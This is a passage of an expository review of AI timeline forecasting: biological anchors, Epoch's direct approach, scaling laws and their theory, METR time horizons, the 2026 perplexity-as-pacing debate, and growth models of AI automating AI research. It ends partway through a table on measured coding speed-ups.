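He disputed the first assumption because he suspected that a network like GPT-3, scaled up to the size of a brain, would stop improving "not very far beyond the GPT-3 level". If he is right, no amount of computation would make the brute-force route work, and the bound does not hold.

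In the dialogue, Yudkowsky's imaginary opponents then point out that he can't consistently claim both that Cotra's date is predictably too late and that it fails even as an upper limit. He concedes that there is "some justice to that", and now makes two separate claims. He says that her calculation gives almost no information about when transformative AI will arrive, and that his own view of AI makes him expect it sooner than she does.

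Daniel Kokotajlo sided with Open Philanthropy on this point, although he too thought 2050 was too late. He accepted Cotra's framework but argued that the long-horizon anchor, and probably the medium one, was an upper limit on the computation AI would need rather than a central estimate. He had written an essay asking readers to imagine what the researchers of 2020 might do if they suddenly had a trillion times more computation, and he could describe several projects that seemed likely to produce transformative AI. If he is right, the requirement can still be estimated, but most of the probability belongs below 10³⁵ FLOP and the forecast date becomes earlier.

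Later developments have supported Karnofsky and Kokotajlo's view of the method. Language models improved far beyond GPT-3 as developers scaled them up, so Yudkowsky was wrong to guess that they would level off. Alexander finds no change since 2020 big enough to count as the new approach Yudkowsky had expected. The nearest candidate is the discovery around 2024 that models do much better if they compute for longer before answering. Alexander judges it too small to have undermined a forecast that spans twelve orders of magnitude.

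Yudkowsky did better than Cotra on the date. He had reasoned that either deep learning would succeed soon or people would find something better before the 2050s, and that either way transformative AI would arrive earlier than she forecast. Alexander had reported in his first review of the dispute, *Biological Anchors*, that Yudkowsky once offered the economist Bryan Caplan even odds on 2030, though not entirely seriously. Cotra moved her median to 2040 in 2022. That change also weakens one of Yudkowsky's jibes, that her median was exactly thirty years away, the same distance at which AI forecasters had been placing human-level AI for decades.

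We have learned less since then about which anchor was right. Cotra meant the short-horizon anchor for the case in which a model learns from quick feedback and its skills then carry over to longer work. Alexander thinks the evidence since then has ruled it out, because AI can already do most tasks that take people a few seconds, and many that take hours, without having transformed the economy. But he confuses the length of the tasks a model can do with how quickly it gets feedback in training. Language models acquired most of their knowledge by predicting the next word, and they can now work for hours, which is, if anything, evidence for shorter horizons.

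### A requirement from scaling laws

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, tried to estimate the computation needed without relying on biology. Their "direct approach", developed at Epoch AI, starts from Alan Turing's idea that if nobody can tell an AI's work from an expert's, the AI must be at least as competent as the expert. Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, illustrates this with computer code. If nobody can tell whether an expert programmer or an AI wrote it, the AI can program.

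The reverse isn't true. A program can play Go far better than any human and be easy to recognise by its style. Computation that is enough for perfect imitation may therefore be much more than competence needs, and the method yields an upper bound:

1. A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. Scaling laws, which are fitted formulas for how prediction error falls as training grows, give the error for any amount of computation. Some error always remains, because human writing is itself unpredictable. The rest is the gap between the model and human writers.
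2. A judge reads a text without knowing whether a person or the model wrote it. Every token provides a little evidence, and on average the amount of evidence equals the gap.
3. A perfect judge who starts out undecided needs about 1.76 / gap tokens to become 90% sure. Halving the gap doubles the length of text the judge has to read, as *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* also explains.
4. Human judges miss most of the clues, so they need more text than a perfect judge by some "slowdown" factor.
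5. The forecaster chooses how long a text the model must be able to produce without being found out, works back to the gap, and reads the computation off the scaling law.

Epoch AI based the length on scientific papers, since an AI that could do science would very likely be transformative. A typical paper has about 5,600 tokens, and the central guess for the slowdown is 53. The gap must then be 53 × 1.76 / 5,600, or about 0.017. Under the scaling law Epoch AI used, reaching that gap takes roughly 10³¹ FLOP.

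Steps four and five are the weak ones, because the slowdown and the length both came from polls of Epoch AI's staff, and small differences in either change the computation requirement a lot. In this scaling law, computation has to grow by a factor of about 90 to halve the gap. The staff's estimates of the length ranged from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, which by itself changes the requirement by about 13 orders of magnitude, as much as the difference between Cotra's lifetime and evolution anchors. At 21,000 tokens, in the middle of that range, the requirement is about 5 × 10³⁴ FLOP, almost the same as her medium-horizon anchor.

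It's also doubtful that imitating papers is the same as doing science. A skilled fraud can write up an experiment that never took place, and a judge who only reads the paper may not notice. A judge who could repeat the experiment would be harder to fool, but the slowdown for that judge would be different. And the scaling law describes average error on internet text, most of which isn't science.

One advantage of the direct approach over the anchors is that people can test it. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them to decide quickly and accurately whether a person wrote it. Researchers could then measure the slowdown, instead of guessing it, by comparing the volunteers' speed with a perfect judge's. They could also test the method on chess or Go, where they already know how much computation it took to reach human level.

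Epoch AI combined the bound with forecasts of spending, hardware and algorithms. It also lowered the requirement by an amount it chose by judgement, reasoning that an upper bound is not a best guess. The resulting model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030, with a median of 2029. An earlier version had a median of 2036, before Epoch AI raised its assumed growth in investment and algorithmic progress. Epoch AI cautioned that these figures were not its overall view of when transformative AI would arrive. In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Matthew Barnett wrote that the approach would most likely turn out to be useless for this purpose, but that he thought the existing models were probably even worse.

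## Scaling laws and the step from predicted loss to predicted abilities

The direct approach used a scaling law to turn a level of prediction error into an amount of computation. Scaling laws have produced some of the most accurate forecasts in AI. But they are used to forecast how well a model will predict text, and a date for transformative AI depends on what the model will be able to do.

Developers use pretraining loss to measure how well a model predicts text. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate", and its loss on that word is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The pretraining loss is the average of this value over every token in a text the model hasn't seen. A model that gives the right token a 50% chance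 has a loss of 0.69 on it, and one that gives it a 10% chance has a loss of 2.30, so lower is better. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so a loss of 0.69 is a perplexity of 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

### The formula and one prediction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models for *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), and fitted this formula to their losses:

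***L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵃ + *B*/*D*ᵇ**

- ***L*** is the loss.
- ***E*** is the floor, the error that would remain even for a perfect predictor. The fit put it at 1.69.
- ***A*/*N*ᵃ** is the error that comes from the model's limited size. *N* is its number of parameters, *A* is 406.4 and *a* is 0.34.
- ***B*/*D*ᵇ** is the error that comes from limited training text. *D* is the number of tokens, *B* is 410.7 and *b* is 0.28.

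DeepMind already had a model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters. The team planned a second one, Chinchilla, with a quarter of the parameters and nearly five times the text. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so the two cost roughly the same. Putting their sizes into the formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
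| Floor | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Error from limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Error from limited text | 0.251 | 0.163 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |

As expected, the smaller model, Chinchilla, outperformed Gopher on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Chinchilla got about 67.5% of the questions right and Gopher about 60%.

Developers had been building models like Gopher because of an earlier scaling law. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI, found trends that held over more than seven orders of magnitude of computation, with each tenfold increase lowering the loss by about 11%. It advised a developer with ten times the computation to build a model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by a factor of about 3.2. They traced much of the disagreement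 to a training setting that the OpenAI team hadn't adjusted to the length of each run. The 2020 curves fitted their data very well, but following the advice drawn from them wasted computation.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the best-known success. Shortly after training began, the company predicted GPT-4's final loss almost exactly, using only models trained with at most a ten-thousandth as much computation.

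### Theory or curve-fitting?

OpenAI didn't need to know why loss falls along such a curve to extend it, but a fitted curve is less reliable beyond the data it was fitted to. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed DeepMind's data from a chart in the original paper and refitted the formula. The new fit predicts a loss of 1.97 for Chinchilla, close to the original 1.94. But it puts the floor, the loss that perfect prediction would reach, at 1.82 instead of 1.69, which cuts the gap between Chinchilla and the floor from 0.25 to 0.16. The direct approach calculates its requirement from that gap, so it depends on the part of the formula that the data constrain least.

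A theory of scaling would predict the exponents *a* and *b* before anyone trained the models. One candidate starts from the number of independent ways in which the data vary, which mathematicians call the dimension of the data manifold. Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Suppose the data vary in *d* independent ways. A network with *N* parameters divides this space into about *N* regions and fits a simple function in each.
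2. The width of a region shrinks as *N* to the power −1/*d*. With two dimensions, four times as many regions halve the width. With ten dimensions it takes 1,024 times as many.
3. The error inside a region grows as the square of its width, and the loss grows as the square of the error. The loss therefore falls as *N* to the power −4/*d*.

So *a* should be about 4/*d*, which means we can predict it by counting the dimensions. The rule worked well for small networks trained to imitate other small networks. For language, Kaplan's 2020 exponent of 0.076 would imply about 53 dimensions, but estimates of the dimension of text are too rough to test the rule well.

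*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) instead assumes that predicting text takes a huge number of separate skills, a few needed constantly and most needed rarely, and that a model learns them in order of frequency. If the frequencies follow the right power law, each new skill helps a little less than the last, and the total loss falls smoothly even though the model gains every skill abruptly. A larger model has room for more skills, while more text helps only by showing the model rare skills often enough to learn them. The two exponents should therefore be related by *b* = *a* / (1 + *a*), which makes *b* always smaller than *a*.

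| Fit | Measured *a* | Predicted *b* | Measured *b* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, 2020 | 0.076 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.35 | 0.26 | 0.37 |

The prediction comes close only for the 2022 fit, which later turned out to be faulty. In the other two fits, *b* is larger than *a*, so the simplest version of the theory is probably wrong.

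*Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) starts from the observation that language models store many more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts interfere with one another. Geometry implies that this interference should fall in inverse proportion to the network's width, an exponent of 1. Liu, Liu and Gore measured an exponent of about 0.9 in four families of open models.

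*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to what a forecaster would want, because it takes its numbers from the text alone. The connection between two words weakens as they get further apart, at a rate *β*. A reader's uncertainty about the next word falls as the context gets longer, at a rate *γ*. In a limited amount of text, random noise hides the weakest connections, so a model can learn to use only a limited length of context, which grows with more text. This gives the scaling exponent *b* = *γ* / (2*β*). Cagnetta and colleagues measured both rates in two collections of text, then trained small models from scratch, and the models' exponents matched the predicted ones without any adjustment.

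That is a prediction from theory, but it covers only the exponent for text in small models. Nobody can yet derive the floor or the constants *A* and *B*, so developers must still train a series of small models before they can predict the loss of a large one. Even with a complete theory of loss, forecasters would still need a way to predict what a model with a given loss can do.

### From loss to test scores

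Abilities often seem to appear suddenly as models grow, even while the loss falls smoothly. Part of the reason is arithmetic, as in a ten-step problem where a mistake in any step ruins the answer.

| Chance of a mistake at each step | Chance of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.6% |
| 20% | 11% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 5% | 60% |
| 2.5% | 78% |

The error at each step falls steadily, halving every time, but someone who looks only at final answers sees the model go from being unable to solve the problem to usually solving it within two or three halvings.

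Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, found that more than 92% of the sudden gains reported on a large collection of tests appeared under two all-or-nothing scoring rules. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the jumps became smooth curves, which make an ability easier to predict. But an engineer needs the whole bridge calculation to be right, so the jump in usefulness is real. Predicting when it will happen requires a rough estimate of how many steps the job has and how fast the error rate is falling.

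A model's average score across many tests is easier to predict than its score on a single test. In *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024), David Owen predicted scores for models trained with ten times more computation than the models his predictions were based on. He was off by an average of about 6 percentage points for a combined score and 18 points for individual tasks. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined published results and found that performance scaled predictably only 39% of the time, and that seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could reverse the pattern.

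Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, attribute much of the difficulty of predicting benchmark accuracy to how researchers ask the questions. They trained 255 small models and tested them on MMLU. In the usual format, where the model picks a letter, training compute explained only 28% of the variation in loss on the answers. When they scored the full text of each answer along with its letter, compute explained 61%, and the best accuracy hardly changed. They could then predict loss from compute, and accuracy from loss using an S-shaped curve. That curve also worked for models from other developers.

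To fit an S-shaped curve relating loss to an ability, a forecaster needs some models that fail and some that succeed. There are plenty of both for MMLU. For an ability that no model has yet, such as running a research laboratory, the forecaster doesn't know at what loss the curve will start to rise.

Both the loss and how fast it improves depend on whose writing the model is predicting, so a single loss figure can obscure different rates of progress. Held and colleagues found that models trained on one academic and legal collection began with a loss 29% higher on humanities questions than on science and mathematics. With 100 times more computation, the gap shrank to less than 5%. For models trained on web pages, the same increase narrowed the gap only from 21% to 12%. Models also improved faster on the English of countries with more English speakers online, and some regional varieties fell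 further behind American English.

### METR's time horizon

Because loss is such an indirect guide to ability, many forecasters prefer to extrapolate a measure of the work that AI can do. The most influential is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR measures it like this:

1. Skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and METR records how long they take. The tasks range from a few seconds to many hours.
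2. AI models attempt the same tasks several times each.
3. For each model, METR fits an S-shaped curve to its success rate against the logarithm of the human time.
4. The task length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's time horizon.

AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's developers, uses the example of Claude Opus 4.5, which has a time horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. The model itself may work for much less time than that, or for longer.

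METR first estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time at about 3.5 months for models from 2024 and 2025, which means roughly tenfold growth a year instead of 3.3-fold. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024. Around that time, developers began using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, to train models to reason at length before answering.

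The acceleration may not extend to all tasks. Epoch AI found none on WeirdML, a coding test that allows models only five submissions and no outside tools. Epoch's researchers suggest that recent reinforcement learning hasn't focused on work under such tight limits.

METR warns against treating a five-hour horizon as the ability to do any five-hour job. Its tasks have clear goals and a computer can score most of them, while real work is often vague and involves other people. The horizon is also much shorter if the AI must succeed 80% of the time rather than 50%. In addition, METR measures task length by timing people who are new to the material. On METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was also reporting that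 these capabilities were getting harder to measure. Once a model solves nearly every task in the set, its success rate would fall to 50% only on tasks longer than any METR has tested, and METR has to guess how long those tasks would be.

Errors of this kind affect the level of the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked the data to allow for uncertainty about the human times. A systematic error of plausible size could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. An error that lengthens every horizon by the same factor doesn't change the doubling time. It would change if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, but the analyst couldn't test for that.

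A doubling of AI's time horizon doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are hardly easier for AI than tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Between 2023 and early 2025, leading models moved through this easier range, which may have made progress in those years look faster than it was.

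In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared benchmark-based horizons with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as the one at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. If the ratio of 33 were constant, it would only delay the forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at the recent pace. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolation implied. If that continues, the forecast has the wrong growth rate, which is a worse error in the waiting-time formula than a wrong starting horizon.

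### The break in the loss trend in 2026

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI companies use perplexity as a shared measure of progress and of how far they should go before their safety work catches up. He published the losses on OpenAI's own code of the company's base models, which have finished pretraining but not the later stages that make them useful assistants. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. On a typical token, these models gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, 40% and 47%, respectively.

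Most of that fall was recent. METR researchers Cotra and Denain fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' losses in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February, 7.1 times as fast. The ratio ranges from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

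Some of the break could come from how OpenAI measured it. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a change, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, in how OpenAI splits text into tokens. Longer tokens are harder to predict, so such a change can hide real progress. Toby Ord suspected that the shape of the curve was an artefact, and pointed out that newer models train on more code, which would improve their scores on a test made of code. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* makes the worry about code less serious. It measured 19 open models on code, web pages and other text, and the three sets of scores agreed closely.

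If the break is real, the scaling formula gives the effective compute needed to produce it. Under DeepMind's exponents, each halving of the gap between the loss and its floor takes about 90 times as much effective compute, the same factor as in the direct approach. Nobody has published the floor for OpenAI's code, so the table uses three possible values, each with a starting loss of 0.9.

| Assumed floor | Yearly growth in effective compute for a fall of 0.022 a year | For a fall of 0.156 a year |
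|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 times | 3.5 times |
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 7.1 times |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times | 25 times |

These figures are only illustrative, because the exponents come from a different kind of text. But unless the floor is high, the slow years are harder to explain than the fast one. The Epoch AI data that revealed the error in Cotra's old forecast implied that effective compute was growing about 10.7-fold a year, but before 2026 OpenAI's loss fell as if effective compute were growing less than 1.5-fold a year.

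In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers an explanation that fits this well. gw argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it fixed the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a large stock of unused computing power at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described that spring's model in similar terms. If so, much of the break is OpenAI catching up, and the fast rate should slow once it has caught up. Anthropic's loss curve gives some support to this. Techkoll reports METR's view that Anthropic's loss also fell faster in 2026, but that the change was less clear, partly because its loss had kept falling while OpenAI's was nearly flat. AI systems that helped with the research could also have contributed to the break.

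### What the loss leaves out

Judged by loss alone, OpenAI's models barely improved between 2023 and 2025. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. Yet the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising faster during those years. When the loss began to fall quickly in 2026, neither that index nor METR's showed a corresponding change in trend.

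Jared Kaplan, who had led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't reflect the reinforcement learning that follows. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives his examples, with scores on a capability index:

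| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, but their capability scores differ by 22 points. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes this gap largely to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models compared but ranks third in capability. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet also had nearly the same loss, while their capability scores rose from 130 to 140.

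Kaplan also objected to limiting loss because companies could shift the number by changing how they train or how they format the test, and because the limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of the first problem in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never uses the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity is infinite because it gives zero probability to any text containing a Z.

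Ivanov estimated how much capabilities improve without a fall in loss. Among the 19 open models, which date from January 2025 to July 2026, capability scores rose by 6.9 points a year at a fixed perplexity. The best open models as a group gained 13.3 points a year. About 52% of that progress would therefore have happened without any improvement in prediction, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. The estimate may not carry over to the leading companies' models.

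On 5 December, METR offered its own hypothesis to explain the mismatch. As Techkoll describes it, models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use extra tokens to reason. Benchmarks don't limit how much a model writes, so better use of those tokens can raise its scores while its loss hardly changes. This would explain why the capability scores rose quickly when OpenAI was working on reasoning and didn't rise above their trend when it returned to pretraining.

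### Laws that hold the method fixed

The break of 2026 doesn't contradict any scaling law. Scaling laws predict how loss changes when a developer uses more computation with the same method, while Cotra and Denain plot their lines against date. Raschka wanted to see the same chart plotted against training computation, which would help separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods, but OpenAI hasn't published one.

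Changes in data and model design matter a great deal over several years. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on different combinations of public model designs and public text collections, using one of each from every year between 2019 and 2025. Better text made training 12 times more efficient, and better designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, a developer in 2025 could match a 2019 model with about 1/44 of the computation. A forecast that extended a 2019 scaling law for six years would have missed these gains.

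Small experiments may miss algorithmic improvements that help more as models get larger. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a new design makes training 1.1 times more efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times more efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Such a design changes the scaling law's exponents as well as its constants, and a forecaster who tested it only on small models would dismiss it.

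OpenAI could predict GPT-4's loss so well because it controlled the training method and kept it the same from the smallest model to the largest. A forecaster looking several years ahead also has to predict which methods will be used.

Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. Getting there from the model at 0.76 would take about five or six months at the 2026 rate, or about three years at the earlier rate. But no derivation supports this target. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Larsen and colleagues find it plausible that today's base models are already good enough, and that better training after pretraining could turn one into a Superhuman AI Researcher, in which case the loss would not have to fall further.

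## Models in which AI speeds up AI research

AI systems now help find better training methods, so the growth rate in the waiting-time formula may depend on how good AI already is. If better AI speeds up research, which in turn improves AI, a forecast that assumes a constant rate could predict a date that is years too late. The speed-up could also be modest and temporary. Economists had a model that can be used to distinguish these two cases long before anyone applied it to AI.

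### The growth model and its threshold

In 1995 the economist Charles Jones noted that rich economies employed several times as many researchers as before but weren't growing any faster. He argued that this was because ideas get harder to find. Jones and three colleagues later calculated that keeping Moore's Law going took 18 times as many researchers in the 2010s as in the early 1970s.

For AI, let *A* be the quality of the software, meaning how much capability a developer gets out of a given amount of computation, and let *E* be research effort. The model is:

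**growth rate of *A* = constant × (*E* to the power *p*) / (*A* to the power *q*)**

The exponent *p* is usually below 1, because researchers get in each other's way and duplicate work. The exponent *q* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

1. Suppose people do all the research and effort grows at a steady rate. The growth of *A* settles at *p*/*q* times the growth of effort, so each doubling of effort buys *p*/*q* doublings of software quality.
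2. Now suppose AI does all the research. If the software gets twice as good, the same chips can do twice as much research. Effort then grows in proportion to *A*.
3. Replace *E* with *A* in the formula, and the growth rate of *A* becomes proportional to *A* to the power (*p* − *q*).
4. If *p*/*q* is above 1, that power is positive and every improvement makes the next one come faster. If *p*/*q* is below 1, every improvement makes the next one slower.

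The table takes *p* as 0.8 and assumes that the first doubling of *A* takes 12 months.

| | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 0.4, so *p*/*q* = 2 | 12 months | 9.1 | 6.9 | 5.2 | 4.0 |
| *q* = 0.8, so *p*/*q* = 1 | 12 months | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| *q* = 1.2, so *p*/*q* = 0.67 | 12 months | 15.8 | 20.9 | 27.6 | 36.4 |

In the top row, the waits between doublings shrink so quickly that the formula gives infinitely many doublings in about 50 months. No real technology can do that, so the formula must stop working at some point, but we can't tell from the formula when. In the bottom row, five doublings take more than nine years.

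Step one lets us estimate *p*/*q* from the years when people did nearly all the research. Algorithms have recently become about three times more efficient each year, which is 1.6 doublings. If research effort doubled each year over the same period, *p*/*q* is 1.6 and full automation would lead to accelerating growth. If effort quadrupled each year, *p*/*q* is 0.8 and growth wouldn't accelerate. The result depends on what counts as effort, because AI companies have expanded their experiments much faster than their staff. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, of the research group Forethought, used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 for this ratio, with 1.2 in the middle, which is too wide to determine whether full automation would lead to accelerating growth.

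AI can speed up research a lot without crossing the threshold. Suppose AI tools make researchers productive enough to double the growth rate of software, and then the tools stop improving. Because the software improves faster, the remaining ideas get harder sooner, so growth falls back to its old rate. If *q* is 0.4, the software ends up permanently about 5.7 times better than it would have been without the tools.

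### The computation that experiments need

Step two assumed that research effort consists only of thinking and writing code. AI researchers also have to test their ideas by training models, which requires chips that automation doesn't supply.

Models often include this by multiplying the two inputs, each raised to a power, a form economists call Cobb-Douglas. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour to the power 0.55 times experiment computation to the power 0.45. If research effort takes this form and the supply of chips stays fixed, doubling *A* doubles only the labour, so effort grows as *A* to the power 0.55. The threshold for *p*/*q* then rises from 1 to 1 / 0.55, or about 1.8.

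The top row of the table has a *p*/*q* of 2, so it still narrowly passes. Its second doubling now takes 11.7 months instead of 9.1. Only after ten doublings, a thousandfold improvement, does the next one take as little as nine months, so the acceleration, previously a runaway, would now be hard to notice.

Better software, such as a more efficient training method, also lets researchers run the same experiment with less computation. This helps most with small experiments. Tests at the scale of the newest model still take a lot of computation, because developers use the efficiency gains to make each new model bigger.

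Cobb-Douglas may also overstate how well labour can replace chips, because it assumes that enough labour can make up for any shortage of them. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well one input can replace the other, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. In one version of their analysis, labour replaced computation easily, which supports an explosion. When they accounted for experiments having to keep up with the size of the newest models, labour hardly replaced computation at all, which supports a bottleneck.

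### Davidson's takeoff model

Davidson published the first detailed forecast of this kind for Open Philanthropy in 2023. He asked how long it would take to go from AI that could do 20% of the world's intellectual work, weighted by economic value, to AI that could do all of it. Forecasters call this period the takeoff.

Davidson set the training requirement the way Cotra did. His central guess was that AI able to do all tasks would take 10³⁶ FLOP to train with 2020 methods, and that AI able to do 20% of them would take 10,000 times less. If effective compute grew 2.5 times a year, Cotra's long-run rate, closing this gap would take about ten years. But in Davidson's model, AI takes over more tasks as effective compute rises, investors respond by spending more, and AI helps design chips and algorithms. His central estimate for the takeoff from 20% of tasks to all of them was about three years.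 That requires effective compute to grow more than twentyfold a year on average.

The 10,000 figure was as much a guess as the 10³⁶ figure, since nobody in 2023 had seen AI do 20% of intellectual work. Later models replaced the 10,000 figure with milestones inside AI companies, where some data exist.

### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project released its model at the end of December 2025. It covers the automation of AI research in three stages:

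1. **Coding.** The stage ends with the Automated Coder, AI that a company would rather keep than its software engineers.
2. **Research taste.** This is the skill of choosing which experiments to run and working out what the results mean. AI that has it, on top of coding, is a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR).
3. **Everything else.** AI researchers improve AI until it is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all intellectual tasks. The group calls this Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI.

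In each simulated month, coding labour and experiment compute together determine how many experiments researchers can run, and research taste determines how much they learn from each one. This research improves the software, which raises effective compute, and higher effective compute improves both coding and research taste. The model's main parameters are therefore the effective compute an Automated Coder needs, how much each input adds to research, how quickly taste improves, and how fast ideas get harder to find.

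The first version used METR's time horizon to set the requirement for an Automated Coder. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues added two other methods, one using AI companies' revenue and the other, which they preferred, using how much AI speeds up coding. They also changed the model so that a new AI must be trained before better software brings any benefit, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

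They explain the preferred method with a model that has just three inputs. If AI lets programmers work twice as fast, the speed-up is 2 and the gain over working without AI is 1. Assume that the gain keeps doubling at a constant pace:

- Daniel Kokotajlo put the speed-up in August at 2.
- He expected the gain to double every five months.
- He thought an Automated Coder would correspond to a speed-up of 20, which is a gain of 19.

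Going from a gain of 1 to a gain of 19 takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, which leads to May 2028.

The full forecasts also accounted for feedback and each person's judgement. The table gives the median dates for the Automated Coder. The first two rows come from Kokotajlo and colleagues' April update.

| Forecast made in | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland | Brendan Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | late 2029 | early 2032 | – |
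| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | – |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

The August forecasts assume that companies go as fast as they technically can. Three people who used the same model still differed by decades on how long an Automated Coder might take. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance of one by April 2030, while Lifland didn't reach 90% until October 2070.

Thomas Kwa of METR wanted to find out how much of this complexity the forecast needs. In February 2026 he published a version with only eight parameters, according to METR's *Notes*, a page of informal research updates. It predicted that AI would automate 99% of AI research and development in about 2032. The last few per cent matter a great deal because, however fast the AI is, the work can go at most ten times as fast if people still have to do 10% of it, and a hundred times as fast if they have to do 1%.

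Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper on this threshold for METR in July. It models how AI may accelerate AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

### Measurements and guesses

Forecasters can measure some of these inputs from outside, such as the growth of training computation. Every model in this family also depends on how much AI speeds up research today, but forecasters have only weak evidence about that.

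METR ran a trial in which software developers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. Early in 2026 it put the speed-up at between 1.04 and 1.2. METR thought this was too low, because developers who expected AI to help a lot were less willing to take part. In Anthropic's internal survey in April, staff reported an average speed-up of 4. Feeding each figure into the three-input model, and leaving Kokotajlo's other two inputs alone, gives very different dates:

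| Speed-up in August 2026 | Where it comes from | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | the low end of METR's trial | spring 2030 |
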